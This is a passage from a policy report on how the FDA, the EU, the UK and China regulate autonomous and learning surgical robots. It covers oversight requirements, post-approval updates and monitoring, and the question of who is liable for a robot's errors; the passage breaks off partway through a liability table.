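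If special controls cannot manage the risk, the company needs premarket approval. This seems the more likely route for a robot that treats strokes without a person steering it, because an error in a brain artery can kill the patient.

Before any of these decisions, a company usually needs an investigational device exemption to test a high-risk robot on patients. A hospital's ethics board must also approve the test. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الجراحة عن بُعد* reports that on 25 October 2026 a surgeon in Florida used the Chinese Toumai robot to remove the prostate of a patient about 56 kilometres away. A surgical team stood beside the patient throughout the 103-minute operation, ready to take over. The operation took place under an exemption, which permits research but does not let the company market the robot for remote surgery. The first American patient operated on by a learned surgical policy will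 probably also be in such a study.

### The 2026 draft guidance and the robots it leaves out

On 24 September 2026, the FDA posted draft guidance on what companies should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices (*CDRH New*, 2026). Kelly reports that the 50-page draft covers the system's stability and delays, control of the instruments' movement and position, the surgeon's view, software, wireless links, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

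Much of this would also be useful for an autonomous robot. A policy needs accurate position control at least as much as a surgeon does, because a surgeon who sees that an instrument has fallen short can move it further without thinking.

However, the draft does not apply to autonomous robots, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a summary by a company that insures device makers. Medmarc reports that the draft covers software-controlled systems that a qualified practitioner teleoperates from a console in the operating room. It excludes systems with a console elsewhere, though the FDA considers some of the recommendations relevant to these systems and to autonomous robots. The draft also excludes robotic catheters, so the stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding fall outside it both because they are catheters and because they are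 meant to act by themselves.

The boundary is less clear for machines already in use. Medmarc describes the covered systems as under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision". A surgeon supervises the TSolution One while it mills bone but doesn't steer the cutter, so it could arguably count as either supervised or autonomous. A definition based on who chooses the target and who moves the instrument would classify more systems clearly than the word "autonomous" does.

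Companies and patient groups have asked the FDA to change its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that they want the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, asked for more risk-based, less prescriptive guidance in a letter submitted on 23 November, according to Targeted News Service.

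Fewer cybersecurity requirements may be reasonable for a robot that never connects to a network. They would be a poor starting point for later rules on autonomous robots, because no surgeon is at the controls to stop an intruder who alters a policy's commands. The questions about simulation also matter even more for autonomous robots. The surgical simulators described earlier overestimated some success rates and underestimated others, so the FDA would need to specify which claims simulated runs can support.

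The FDA lists finalising the guidance among its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The same list includes final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life and a first draft of guidance on generative AI. Even final FDA guidance doesn't bind companies, which may meet the law's requirements in another way, but most follow it because reviewers expect them to.

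The FDA scheduled a separate workshop on the excluded robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to discuss robots "designed to interact with patients", which excludes robots that only carry supplies along corridors. Medmarc lists the topics as terminology, technical considerations, likely benefits and risks, and future policy, including for robots still in development. The inclusion of terminology suggests that the process is at an early stage. Because of a September 2026 executive order, the agency's web pages now often use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the new term does not change what counts as a medical device.

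### Devices that already adjust treatment

The FDA has long experience with devices that make treatment decisions. In a presentation, FDA staff define autonomous medical devices as those that perform tasks or make decisions with little or no human intervention. Their examples include insulin pumps that adjust the dose and implanted heart devices that detect and correct abnormal rhythms.

These devices use physiologic closed-loop control, in which a sensor measures something in the patient's body, a controller calculates a response and an actuator carries it out (Eglovitch, 2022, *FDA issues draft guidance on assessing physiologic closed-loop control devices*). In an insulin system, the sensor measures glucose, the controller calculates a dose and the pump delivers it. In its draft guidance, the FDA wanted submissions to consider risks from the patient's condition, the device and the way people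 use it. It finalised the guidance in September 2023, along with other documents covered in Citeline's *Four More Guidance Documents Released*.

Insulin systems also show how an autonomous function can get a predicate. In 2016 the FDA gave premarket approval to Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first system to adjust a patient's background insulin automatically. In 2019 the agency granted a De Novo request for Control-IQ, dosing software from Tandem Diabetes Care. Later products could then use the 510(k) route. Autonomous surgery could follow the same path, starting with a narrow function that has good clinical evidence.

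The closed-loop guidance is a better model for dealing with failed sensors and fallback modes than for judging whether a robot can identify anatomy. An insulin controller is meant to keep one number within a range, and doctors can check its sensor against a blood test. If a dose is slightly too high, the controller can reduce the next one. A surgical policy has to recognise a duct in an image, with no separate reading to confirm that it has the right one, and it cannot undo a cut.

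### Testing a device as hospitals test doctors

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 concerns generative AI and isn't specifically about robots. The press release (FDA, 2026) describes a possible framework with two axes for judging risk and a "competency assessment" partly inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated.

The paper could still cover some robots. It defines a generative AI device as one in which generative methods are integral to the output or function, according to National Law Review (2026). Diffusion policies and GR00T-H both generate a robot's movements, so they seem to fit the definition, though most of the paper's examples involve advice, conversation or treatment orders.

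One axis measures how independently the device acts, and the other measures how severe the harm would be if its output were wrong. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives examples from the first axis, from calculating a health risk score to prescribing medication without a person involved. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a function under a clinician's continuous supervision would rank lower than the same function acting by itself.

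This would correct a weakness of the 0-to-5 scale, which puts Senhance and AquaBeam at the same level although an error by AquaBeam can do far more harm. A supervisor who cannot react in time provides little protection, so a robot should move down the independence axis only if its developer has shown that supervisors catch its errors.

#### What a competency test could miss

The case for competency assessment is that nobody can test a flexible device in every situation it might meet. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) quotes the FDA as saying that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". Hospitals assess them through exams, supervised practice and a review of results.

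The FDA's version would have two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking would test the device's knowledge, reasoning and safety behaviour outside clinical care. For systems that act in several steps, it would also test whether they can plan and carry out those steps safely, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Clinical confirmation would then use evidence from real or realistic care. Depending on the risk, this could mean testing the device on old patient data, having clinicians judge its output, or running a prospective study. Independent organisations might run some of the tests.

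A robot should face more testing than a new surgeon does, especially on rare anatomy. A surgeon who passes an exam on typical anatomy has also spent years learning how bodies vary, and can usually tell when something looks wrong. A robot's policy that passes the same test may still clip an unfamiliar duct with high confidence. A flaw in the policy also affects the patients of every robot that runs it, rather than those of a single surgeon.

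One form of clinical confirmation is shadow deployment, in which the device runs during real care without affecting it. A surgical policy could watch an operation and predict each of the surgeon's movements. This would be safe and would produce a lot of data from human patients. But it would mostly measure how closely the predictions match the surgeon's movements, and Yee and colleagues found that policies that matched recordings more closely could behave more dangerously. Shadow deployment can show that a policy would have chosen the wrong duct. But the surgeon's movements determine the policy's next input, so the policy's own errors never build up, and the test cannot show that it could have completed the operation.

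#### Accepting more uncertainty

Arnold & Porter also report that the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. By the rule of three, a surgical robot that completes 300 operations without a serious injury could still have an injury rate as high as about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 operations after approval would result in about 100 serious injuries. With 3,000 injury-free operations before approval, the figure would be about ten.

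That uncertainty may be acceptable for stroke patients who would otherwise go untreated, but hardly for gallbladder patients. A rule that linked the permitted uncertainty to the patient's alternatives would be more defensible than one that allowed the same uncertainty for all robots with good monitoring. Monitoring also has to detect injuries before many more patients have the operation. The system for doing this is still being developed in the United States, where the nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract in December 2026 to build a system that tracks AI devices in hospitals.

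Arnold & Porter describe another idea in the paper, a confidential file that the developer of a general-purpose model could give the FDA and that device companies could refer to in their submissions. A company that adapted NVIDIA's robot model for suturing, for example, might not know exactly what data NVIDIA had used. The file would let FDA reviewers see this information, although the device company and its customers still might not.

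The FDA isn't committed to any of this. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it contains 26 questions for the public, who can comment until 19 October 2026. According to the Mondaq analysis of the paper's break with earlier terminology, the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. The FDA left open whether it already has the legal authority.

### Does a robot surgeon practise medicine?

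Competency assessment raises an older legal argument about the FDA's authority. American states license people to practise medicine, while the FDA regulates the products they use. A surgeon who decides where to cut is practising medicine, so the argument goes that a robot making the same decision is too, and that the FDA has no authority to judge how well it does so. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues raised this problem in *Medical robotics* (2017), which proposed the widely used scale of surgical autonomy from 0 to 5. They observed that a robot at the highest levels would be practising medicine as well as being a device.

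The text of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act supports a narrower limit on the FDA. It prevents the agency from interfering with a health care practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient, and a robot is not a licensed practitioner. The Act also defines a device to include a machine intended to treat disease or affect the structure of the body, with no exception for machines that make decisions. A robot that removes a gallbladder fits this definition whether or not a surgeon steers it.

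The FDA's past decisions also suggest that it would review autonomous medical robots as devices. It already reviews defibrillators that decide whether to recommend or deliver a shock, and insulin systems that decide on a dose, although doctors used to make both decisions. Surgical decisions are harder because they require judgment about the whole patient, which is a reason to require more evidence from a robot that makes them rather than exempt it from federal review.

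FDA approval of an autonomous surgical robot might not be enough, because state law may still require a licensed person to take responsibility for the operation. Without a surgeon in charge, it is unclear who that person would be, and state medical boards have no procedure for examining a robot. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have let an AI system prescribe drugs if both the FDA and the state allowed it. A similar arrangement could work for surgery, with the FDA judging whether the robot performs safely and the states deciding what supervision it needs.

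Surgeons may legally use a device for a purpose the FDA hasn't reviewed if they judge that it will help the patient. If a robot selected such a purpose by itself, it would be carrying out a function its manufacturer had built in, so the manufacturer could hardly call it the surgeon's choice. Companies will probably have to restrict autonomous robots to the procedures the FDA has authorised, even if they let surgeons use the same instruments in other ways.

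### Two sets of rules in the European Union

An autonomous medical robot in the EU has to meet the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), whether or not it uses AI, and may also have to meet the AI Act. Under the MDR, a robot above the lowest risk class needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices. The notified body reviews the design, the manufacturer's quality system and the clinical evidence before issuing the certificate. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the robot.

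Class III, the highest class under the MDR, requires the closest review. It includes treatment devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they treat the patient, such as closed-loop systems. A robot that identifies a duct and then clips it might fit that description, although the rule doesn't mention surgical robots. Class III also covers invasive devices specifically intended to correct a defect of the heart or major vessels through direct contact. The MDR's list of these vessels includes the brain's arteries, so a stroke robot's catheter would very likely be in class III.

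The AI Act adds requirements for software that infers its outputs from the data it receives. It isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules people have written, so it should apply to a learned policy but not to a milling robot that follows a fixed program, even if the robot moves without anyone steering it. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk under the Act if the device needs review by a notified body. The notified body checks the AI requirements during the same review, so the company doesn't need a second certificate.

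The Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. A company that trained a policy on one hospital's uncomplicated operations would struggle to show this. The system must also keep logs, resist attempts to alter its data or model, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, though the Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate for surgery.

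#### Article 14

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It must enable the supervisor, as appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
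- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it does
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last requirement is better than a demand for an emergency stop, because stopping a surgical robot can itself be dangerous. The requirement to allow reversal is harder to apply to a surgical robot than to software whose recommendations a person can reject before acting on them. Nobody can reverse a cut through a bile duct, so oversight has to happen before the robot makes the cut.

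Warning supervisors about over-reliance is weak protection by itself, because they could still miss most of a robot's errors. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. The Act doesn't specify a reaction time or how many robots one person may watch. To check whether oversight is effective, a notified body should therefore ask for tests in which supervisors try to catch staged errors.

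Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that role. This is closer to a binding standard for supervisors than the voluntary American guidance in the previous section, but hospitals still have to work out what competence means for a surgeon who watches a robot.

#### What the Omnibus changed

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules don't yet apply to medical robots. They were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

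Until August 2028, a company can put a surgical robot that uses machine learning on the European market under the MDR alone, if it can satisfy a notified body. The AI Act generally exempts systems already on the market when its rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Aletta, which already has a CE mark, could benefit. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and to avoid major improvements afterwards.

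The European Commission proposed a larger change in December 2025, in a separate revision of the MDR. The revision would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk requirements no longer apply directly, though the Commission could add similar requirements to the device rules later. Companies would have one main set of rules to follow. The effect on patients would depend on how much of Article 14 and the data requirements the new rules kept.

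The American and European boundaries fall in different places:

| Robot | 2026 US draft guidance, as Medmarc summarises it | EU AI Act's high-risk rules, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that a surgeon steers from the same room, without AI | Covered | Not covered |
| Bone-milling robot that follows a fixed program | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| Robot with a learned policy for clipping ducts | Excluded | Covered |
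| Stroke catheter with learned navigation | Excluded | Covered |

The MDR and the FDA's general device law still apply to all four. A hospital transport robot is usually not a medical device under either system, because its maker doesn't intend it to diagnose or treat anyone. In the EU, the new Machinery Regulation applies to such robots from 20 January 2027.

### The United Kingdom and China

Great Britain regulates medical robots under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 and still accepts many devices with a CE mark, so European decisions largely determine which robots British hospitals can buy. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has examined AI devices through the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test products and evidence with the regulator before approval. The first products tested were all software. A National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare,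 set up in September 2025, is advising the agency on new rules. If those rules focus on diagnostic software, they will leave open most questions about robots that act on a patient's body.

China's National Medical Products Administration classifies AI software partly by how well established its algorithm is. Under guidance from 2021, software that uses an unproven algorithm to assist medical decisions goes into class III, the highest. Guidance from 2022 lists what companies should submit about their training data, algorithm and testing. In July 2025 the agency named medical robots among the advanced devices it wants to support with better classification, standards and review. Regulators can use these documents to assess a robot's software, but an algorithm's record in reading scans is weak evidence of whether it can move an instrument safely.

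China has moved faster than the United States on remote surgery. MicroPort MedBot announced in 2025 that the Chinese regulator had approved its Toumai robot for remote operations, while the Florida operation the following year was still part of a study. A surgeon steers the robot in both countries, so the Chinese approval isn't a precedent for a robot that chooses its own movements.

### Technical standards

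Laws set general requirements, and standards describe how engineers can meet them. The most relevant document on autonomy is IEC TR 60601-4-1, the technical report from which Lee and colleagues took the four functions that define their levels. It helps a company work out which of these functions the robot takes over and what new hazards follow. For example, if the robot selects the duct, the company has to treat a wrong selection as a hazard and decide who would notice it. The report treats the degree of autonomy as separate from the degree of risk, which is consistent with the FDA's two axes. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no pass/fail criteria.

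Other standards have requirements that a laboratory can test. IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety of robotically assisted surgical equipment, and IEC 60601-1-10 covers closed-loop controllers. ISO 14971 describes how to identify and control risks for any medical device. Testing against these standards is a good way to find electrical faults, unintended movement and missing alarms, but they were not written to determine whether a neural network will recognise an aberrant bile duct.

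IEC 62366-1, a usability standard, covers how people use the robot. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* recommends testing with each kind of user, including the surgeon, the bedside assistant and the circulating nurse. For today's robots, such a test might check whether the nurse can attach an instrument correctly. In a similar test of an autonomous robot, a company could have it aim at the wrong duct without warning and check whether anyone stops it in time.

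## What if the robot keeps learning after approval?

A regulator approves the version of a robot that the company tested. The company may later want to change the robot's policy, especially once hospitals have recorded thousands of procedures with it. The company has four options.

| Arrangement | Data that go in | Who checks the result | How to reverse an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | None after approval | The regulator, once; the manufacturer then watches for problems | There is nothing to reverse, so a bad model has to be replaced or withdrawn |
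| Periodic updates by the manufacturer | New recordings that the manufacturer selects | The manufacturer, under a plan the regulator has authorised or before a new review | Reinstall the previous version |
| Updates pooled from many hospitals | Recordings, or changes to the policy's weights, from each hospital | The manufacturer tests the combined policy, and hospitals can test it locally | Reinstall the previous version everywhere; removing one hospital's influence means retraining |
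| Learning on the robot itself | The robot's own sensor readings and movements | Mostly automatic checks, perhaps with no human review before the next patient | Restore a saved copy on each robot, since every robot has learned something different |

According to Healthcare Dive, AI devices on the market were "locked" (their models did not learn during use) when the FDA finalised its guidance on planned changes in December 2024. No surgical robot in clinical use is known to retrain its own policy between patients.

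Hospitals can pool what they have learned without sharing recordings. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the new weights to a central computer, which averages them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the set of weights from hospital $k$, $n_k$ is the number of recordings it used and $N$ is the total. A hospital with 600 of 1,000 recordings has 60% of the influence. *Evolving surgical teams* lists a system that uses federated learning to detect objects in surgical video, a simpler task than moving an instrument. The method protects privacy, but the central team cannot check the recordings for bad ones.

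### The case for updating

A fixed model is easier to test because evidence about it keeps accumulating, but the conditions it works in change. Hospitals buy new cameras and needles and start operating on older or sicker patients. Instruments also wear down, as they did in Nelson and colleagues' tests.

Sharon Davis and colleagues found a slower decline in software that predicts kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals. Over the nine years after training, their models still ranked patients by risk well but increasingly overestimated that risk. A robot that used such a score to decide when to call a surgeon would raise more and more false alarms, even though its software had not changed.

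### EndoRSI: improving a policy from its failures

In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a faster way to update a robot that steers an endoscope into an opening. EndoForge, an AI agent that writes code, analyses each batch of physical trials and prepares the next version of the robot's control policy. A person authorises each version, resets the robot, labels the outcome and can stop the motors. The agent has no connection to the camera or motors while the robot is armed, so the robot does not relearn during a procedure.

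The agent began with recordings of two other skills: following a target in a pig's stomach and moving through an artificial colon. Its first insertion method combined these skills with a simple rule, to steer towards the opening and then advance. Replaying the recordings suggested that the rule worked, but on the robot the endoscope lunged forward, typically within 0.15 seconds, and the operator had to use the emergency stop in all 16 attempts.

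The team then switched to a policy that chose steering and forward movement together. Each of its four generations made 21 attempts at a 10-millimetre hole in a silicone phantom. The first generation succeeded 2 times, the second 8, the third 14 and the fourth 17. The first generation needed five emergency stops, and the later ones needed none.

The whole policy stayed fixed during each trial. Between generations, the agent retrained the smaller network that produces movements, while the large network that interprets images and instructions stayed fixed. The written instruction also changed each time, and the motor settings changed once, between the first and second generations.

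The second generation learned only from the first generation's two successes. The next two generations also learned from failures. For the last 35% of each failed attempt, and wherever the endoscope had advanced while bending sharply, the agent replaced the recorded forward movement with zero but kept the recorded steering. The policy learned from these examples when to stop advancing, but not where to steer instead.

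The improvement from the first generation to the fourth is too large to put down to chance, but the evidence for each single step is weaker. The rise from 14 to 17 successes, for example, could easily be luck (P = 0.48). A company that tested each update this lightly could release a worse policy and believe it was better.

Ng and colleagues then tested the fourth generation, without further training, on six tracheae taken from slaughtered pigs. In each trachea, the endoscope made seven attempts to travel from one end to the other. It succeeded in all 21 attempts in the first three tracheae and 16 of 21 in the other three, failing once in the fourth and twice each in the fifth and sixth. The recordings do not show why those five attempts failed. In the last three tracheae, the other autonomous policies succeeded in only two to seven of 21 attempts, while an experienced operator and a novice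 each succeeded in all 21 by steering the endoscope themselves.

The second result deserves more weight because the team alternated between methods instead of testing them in blocks. Six tracheae is still a small sample, and the team counted an attempt as successful if the robot reached the far end without an emergency stop, whether or not it harmed the lining.

The same frozen policy also gives some idea of how well a fixed model works when conditions change. On the phantom, it succeeded in 13 of 21 attempts with the endoscope's light off, 13 with a smaller hole beside a bump, and 15 with a thinner endoscope. All three results are below the original 17, although chance could explain each difference.

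### How an update can do harm

#### Losing an old skill

Training a neural network on a new task changes weights that an old task depends on. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other digits. When they trained it to add two, it quickly began getting the earlier sums wrong. A suturing robot retrained on a new needle could get worse with the old one.

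Mixing old recordings into the new training data reduces this risk. EndoForge did this for the first generation, drawing 70% of the training mixture from the original two skills. The update that produced the third generation used only 212 examples, all from insertion trials. Ng and colleagues measured only insertion, so their results do not show whether the final policy could still follow a target in the stomach.

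#### Learning from its own records

A robot's actions affect what it records. If a surgeon takes over whenever a vessel bleeds, the robot's successful recordings will contain little bleeding, and retraining on them will teach it almost nothing about the moments when it needed help.

In a comparison series, Ng and colleagues repeatedly retrained a policy on its own successes and discarded its failures. The policy succeeded in 1, 3, 3 and 3 of 21 attempts. These results fit the idea that a policy cannot learn enough from its successes alone, but the two series also differed in their instructions and motor settings, which could explain some of the gap. On the second set of tracheae, the better motor settings raised the success-only policy's score from 4 to 7 of 21, still well below the other series' 16.

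#### Absorbing one hospital's habits

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that software for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays did worse at a hospital system it had not been trained on. The software was trained on images from two hospital systems. It scored 0.93 on new images from those two but only 0.82 on images from a third, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It had probably used signs of where an image was taken as a shortcut, since pneumonia was much more common at one of the two systems than at the other. A network could tell which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

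A robot that learns on site could pick up movement habits, such as always approaching from the side where one surgeon likes to place the camera. Such a habit may help in that hospital but cause problems when a visiting surgeon sets up the room differently.

#### One bad update for every robot

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers later found signs of network disruption at 759 American hospitals. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A robot therefore needs a way to restore its earlier software even if the new version won't start.

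Some bad updates would be much harder to notice than a crash. Suppose 200 robots each perform two operations a day, and an update causes a complication in an extra 2% of patients, which can take up to 30 days to appear. By day 30, the robots have operated on 12,000 people and harmed an extra 240. If the company had started with five robots, the figures would be 300 and six, but evidence about the new version would also build up more slowly.

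### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the United States, a company normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, federal law has also let the company submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make the changes listed in it without another submission. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) explains what to include in a plan for a device that uses AI, and the FDA reissued it in August 2025. The agency has authorised such plans through all three approval routes.

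#### A plan for a suturing robot

A hypothetical robot closes skin wounds under a surgeon's supervision. The surgeon has to correct 8% of its stitches, and the company expects that share to fall after it collects more recordings.

The plan starts by describing the change. The company will retrain the part of the policy that produces movements, to try to reduce corrections to 5% or less. The robot will use the same needles on the same kinds of wound, and a surgeon will still supervise. Staff will install the same update on every robot, no more than twice a year. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes, and "improve the policy" would be too vague to test.

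Next comes the test protocol, which has to cover four things:

- For data, the company will collect stitches from at least five hospitals, including failed ones. It will keep the test recordings away from the developers and take them from other hospitals.
- For retraining, it will leave the image network unchanged and mix in older recordings so that the robot keeps its existing skills.
- For testing, the new policy will make 600 stitches on fresh tissue, and the surgeon may correct no more than 30. It must also tie knots, handle both approved needles and respond to the stop pedal as well as before.
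- For the release, ten robots will get the update first. Each will keep a copy of the previous version, and surgeons will receive a description of what changed.

Thirty corrections in 600 stitches is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 7.0%. Since the whole interval is below 8%, the result would be good evidence of improvement if the stitches were independent. To bring them closer to independence, the company should spread the stitches over many pieces of tissue. If the surgeon corrects 31 stitches, the update fails, and the company records the failure and does not release the update.

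The guidance also recommends comparing each update with both the latest version and the original. If updates were compared only with the latest version, five that each made the robot one percentage point worse could all pass a test that allowed a one-point loss.

The plan ends with an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. For example, retraining might make the robot miss fewer stitches but pull the thread tighter, which could damage the skin. The company would then add a limit on thread tension to the test protocol.

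#### What a plan does not cover

The company could not use this plan to start suturing bowel, remove the surgeon or add a needle that the plan doesn't mention. A change must keep the device within its intended use and, in general, limited to the conditions and patients for which the FDA authorised it.

The company also can't change the test it promised to use without a new submission. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, a change its plan lists. But it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it needs a new submission. In another example, retrained monitoring software can predict a patient's decline, when previously it could only detect it. The manufacturer can't advertise the new ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing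 it.

Most changes to a plan also need a new submission, and a company that departs from an authorised plan can make its device illegal to sell (Ballard Spahr, 2025). Other companies that use the robot as a predicate must compare their devices with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version later updated under the plan. This makes it harder for unreviewed updates to gradually lower the standard for competitors.

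A plan could allow learning on the robot itself. The FDA says it will consider automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, and suggests that companies limit how far these updates can go. EndoRSI would be hard to fit into a plan because its agent discarded designs and devised new training methods in response to failures, and nobody could have listed those changes in advance. A company could instead use such an agent in the laboratory and submit the finished policy for review.

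#### The European rule

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, and its high-risk rules will apply to medical devices from August 2028. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. When a system keeps learning, its changes do not count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance and the original assessment covered them.

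The Act also requires developers of robots that learn from their own records to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Training a robot only on its successes might well fail this requirement.

A manufacturer still has to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation. For higher-risk devices, the notified body must approve changes to the approved design that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use, so a change planned under the AI Act could still need that approval. The American plan is more useful to a company that wants to release updates quickly, because the company doesn't need a separate FDA decision for each one, but it also leaves the company to judge its own test results.

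### Noticing a decline

Complications are the most important measure of safety, but a rise in them can take a long time to detect. Suppose wounds normally reopen within 30 days in 2% of the suturing robot's patients, and an update doubles this to 4%. In 500 operations, the hospital would expect 10 cases at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If the hospital sets its alarm to go off at 16 cases, there is about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 85% chance of detecting the change.

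A hospital that does ten such operations a week would need 50 weeks to reach 500, plus 30 days to follow up the last patients. Ten such hospitals that pooled their results would need five weeks plus the follow-up. If the rate of an injury rises from 0.3% to 0.6%, it takes about 3,300 operations to get the same expected counts of 10 cases at the old rate and 20 at the new one. The ten hospitals would need 33 weeks to do that many.

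Hospitals will want to check more often than once every 500 operations, but repeating the same test every week would cause many more false alarms. A running total called a CUSUM chart avoids this problem if the hospital sets its alarm level for continuous checking:

$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+w_n)$$

If the monitoring is set to detect a rise in the complication rate from 2% to 4%, $w_n$ is $\ln(0.04/0.02)\approx0.69$ after an operation with a complication and $\ln(0.96/0.98)\approx-0.02$ after one without. Five complications in 25 operations would raise the total from zero to about 3.1. With an alarm level of 3, that would stop the robot long before the 500th operation, but occasional complications spread over many months would not.

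The robot's own logs can reveal problems sooner because the events they record are more common. If the share of operations in which surgeons take over doubles from 10% to 20%, about 100 operations are enough to detect the change, which is one week's worth at the ten hospitals. Other useful measurements include repeated needle grasps, time per stitch, stops by the safety filter, how much the camera images differ from the training data and, for Aletta, refusals.

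Each of these measures has to be broken down by software version, hospital and patient group, since the average can hide a decline in one group. A drop in takeovers can also be misleading, because surgeons who come to trust the robot too much will take over less often even if its errors increase.

#### Who has to report

American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days of learning about them, or within five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. If a device may have caused a death, hospitals have ten working days to report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer and don't have to report malfunctions.

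These rules work best when one event clearly points to the device. If the rate of reopened wounds rises from 2% to 4%, each case still looks like an ordinary complication, so no surgeon may think to report it. European rules partly address this. Manufacturers must report most serious incidents within 15 days and deaths within ten, but they must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents or expected side effects if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. To detect such an increase, they need to know how many operations took place as well as how many went wrong.

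#### When to suspend

In its guidance, the FDA asks how a manufacturer will respond to unexpected problems and whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier version, but sets no numerical thresholds. A company should choose these before the release, when it has less reason to explain away a bad result. For the suturing robot, the company could stop sending the update to more hospitals if takeovers double, and suspend new procedures if 16 wounds reopen in 500 operations. It should suspend the robot after even one unexplained movement that seriously injures a patient, regardless of the overall statistics.

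Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a hospital that has reason to think using a covered system presents a risk to health or safety will also have to suspend the system and inform its provider and the authorities.

Returning to the previous version helps only if the update caused the problem. If complications rose because the hospital changed its needles or began treating frailer patients, the old version may do just as badly. The monitoring team should check whether robots that never received the update got worse at the same time. If they did, hospitals need to keep the robots out of use until the manufacturer finds the cause.

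## Who is accountable when the robot makes an error?

Learned surgical policies have not yet operated on patients, so no court has had to decide who is accountable when one makes an error. A hypothetical case can show how existing law might apply. A company sells a robot that clips and cuts the cystic duct and artery during gallbladder surgery. The company started from another firm's general surgical model and trained it further, partly on an open dataset from a university. In some of the university's recordings, an annotator had mislabelled an aberrant right hepatic duct, which drains part of the liver, as the cystic duct.

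The patient has this variant. The surgeon frees the lower end of the gallbladder, hands over to the robot and watches with one foot near a stop pedal. The robot clips the aberrant duct and cuts it 40 seconds later. The surgeon does not notice, and the patient needs a second operation to repair the duct.

### What the patient has to prove

| Possible defendant | What the patient must prove, besides the injury | Evidence the defendant holds |
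|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | A reasonably careful surgeon would have checked the anatomy better or stopped the robot in time | Operation notes, training record, account of what the screen showed |
| Hospital | It chose, trained or staffed badly, or it employs a surgeon who was negligent | Credentialing file, staffing and maintenance records, warnings from the manufacturer |
| Manufacturer | The robot was defective, and the defect caused the cut | Robot logs, test results, training data, complaints from other hospitals |
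| Model developer | Its model was already defective, or it was careless, and the fault carried over into the robot | Records of the original training, known weaknesses |
| Dataset publisher | It owed the patient a duty of care, labelled carelessly, and the wrong labels changed what the robot did | Annotators' instructions and qualifications, error reports from users |

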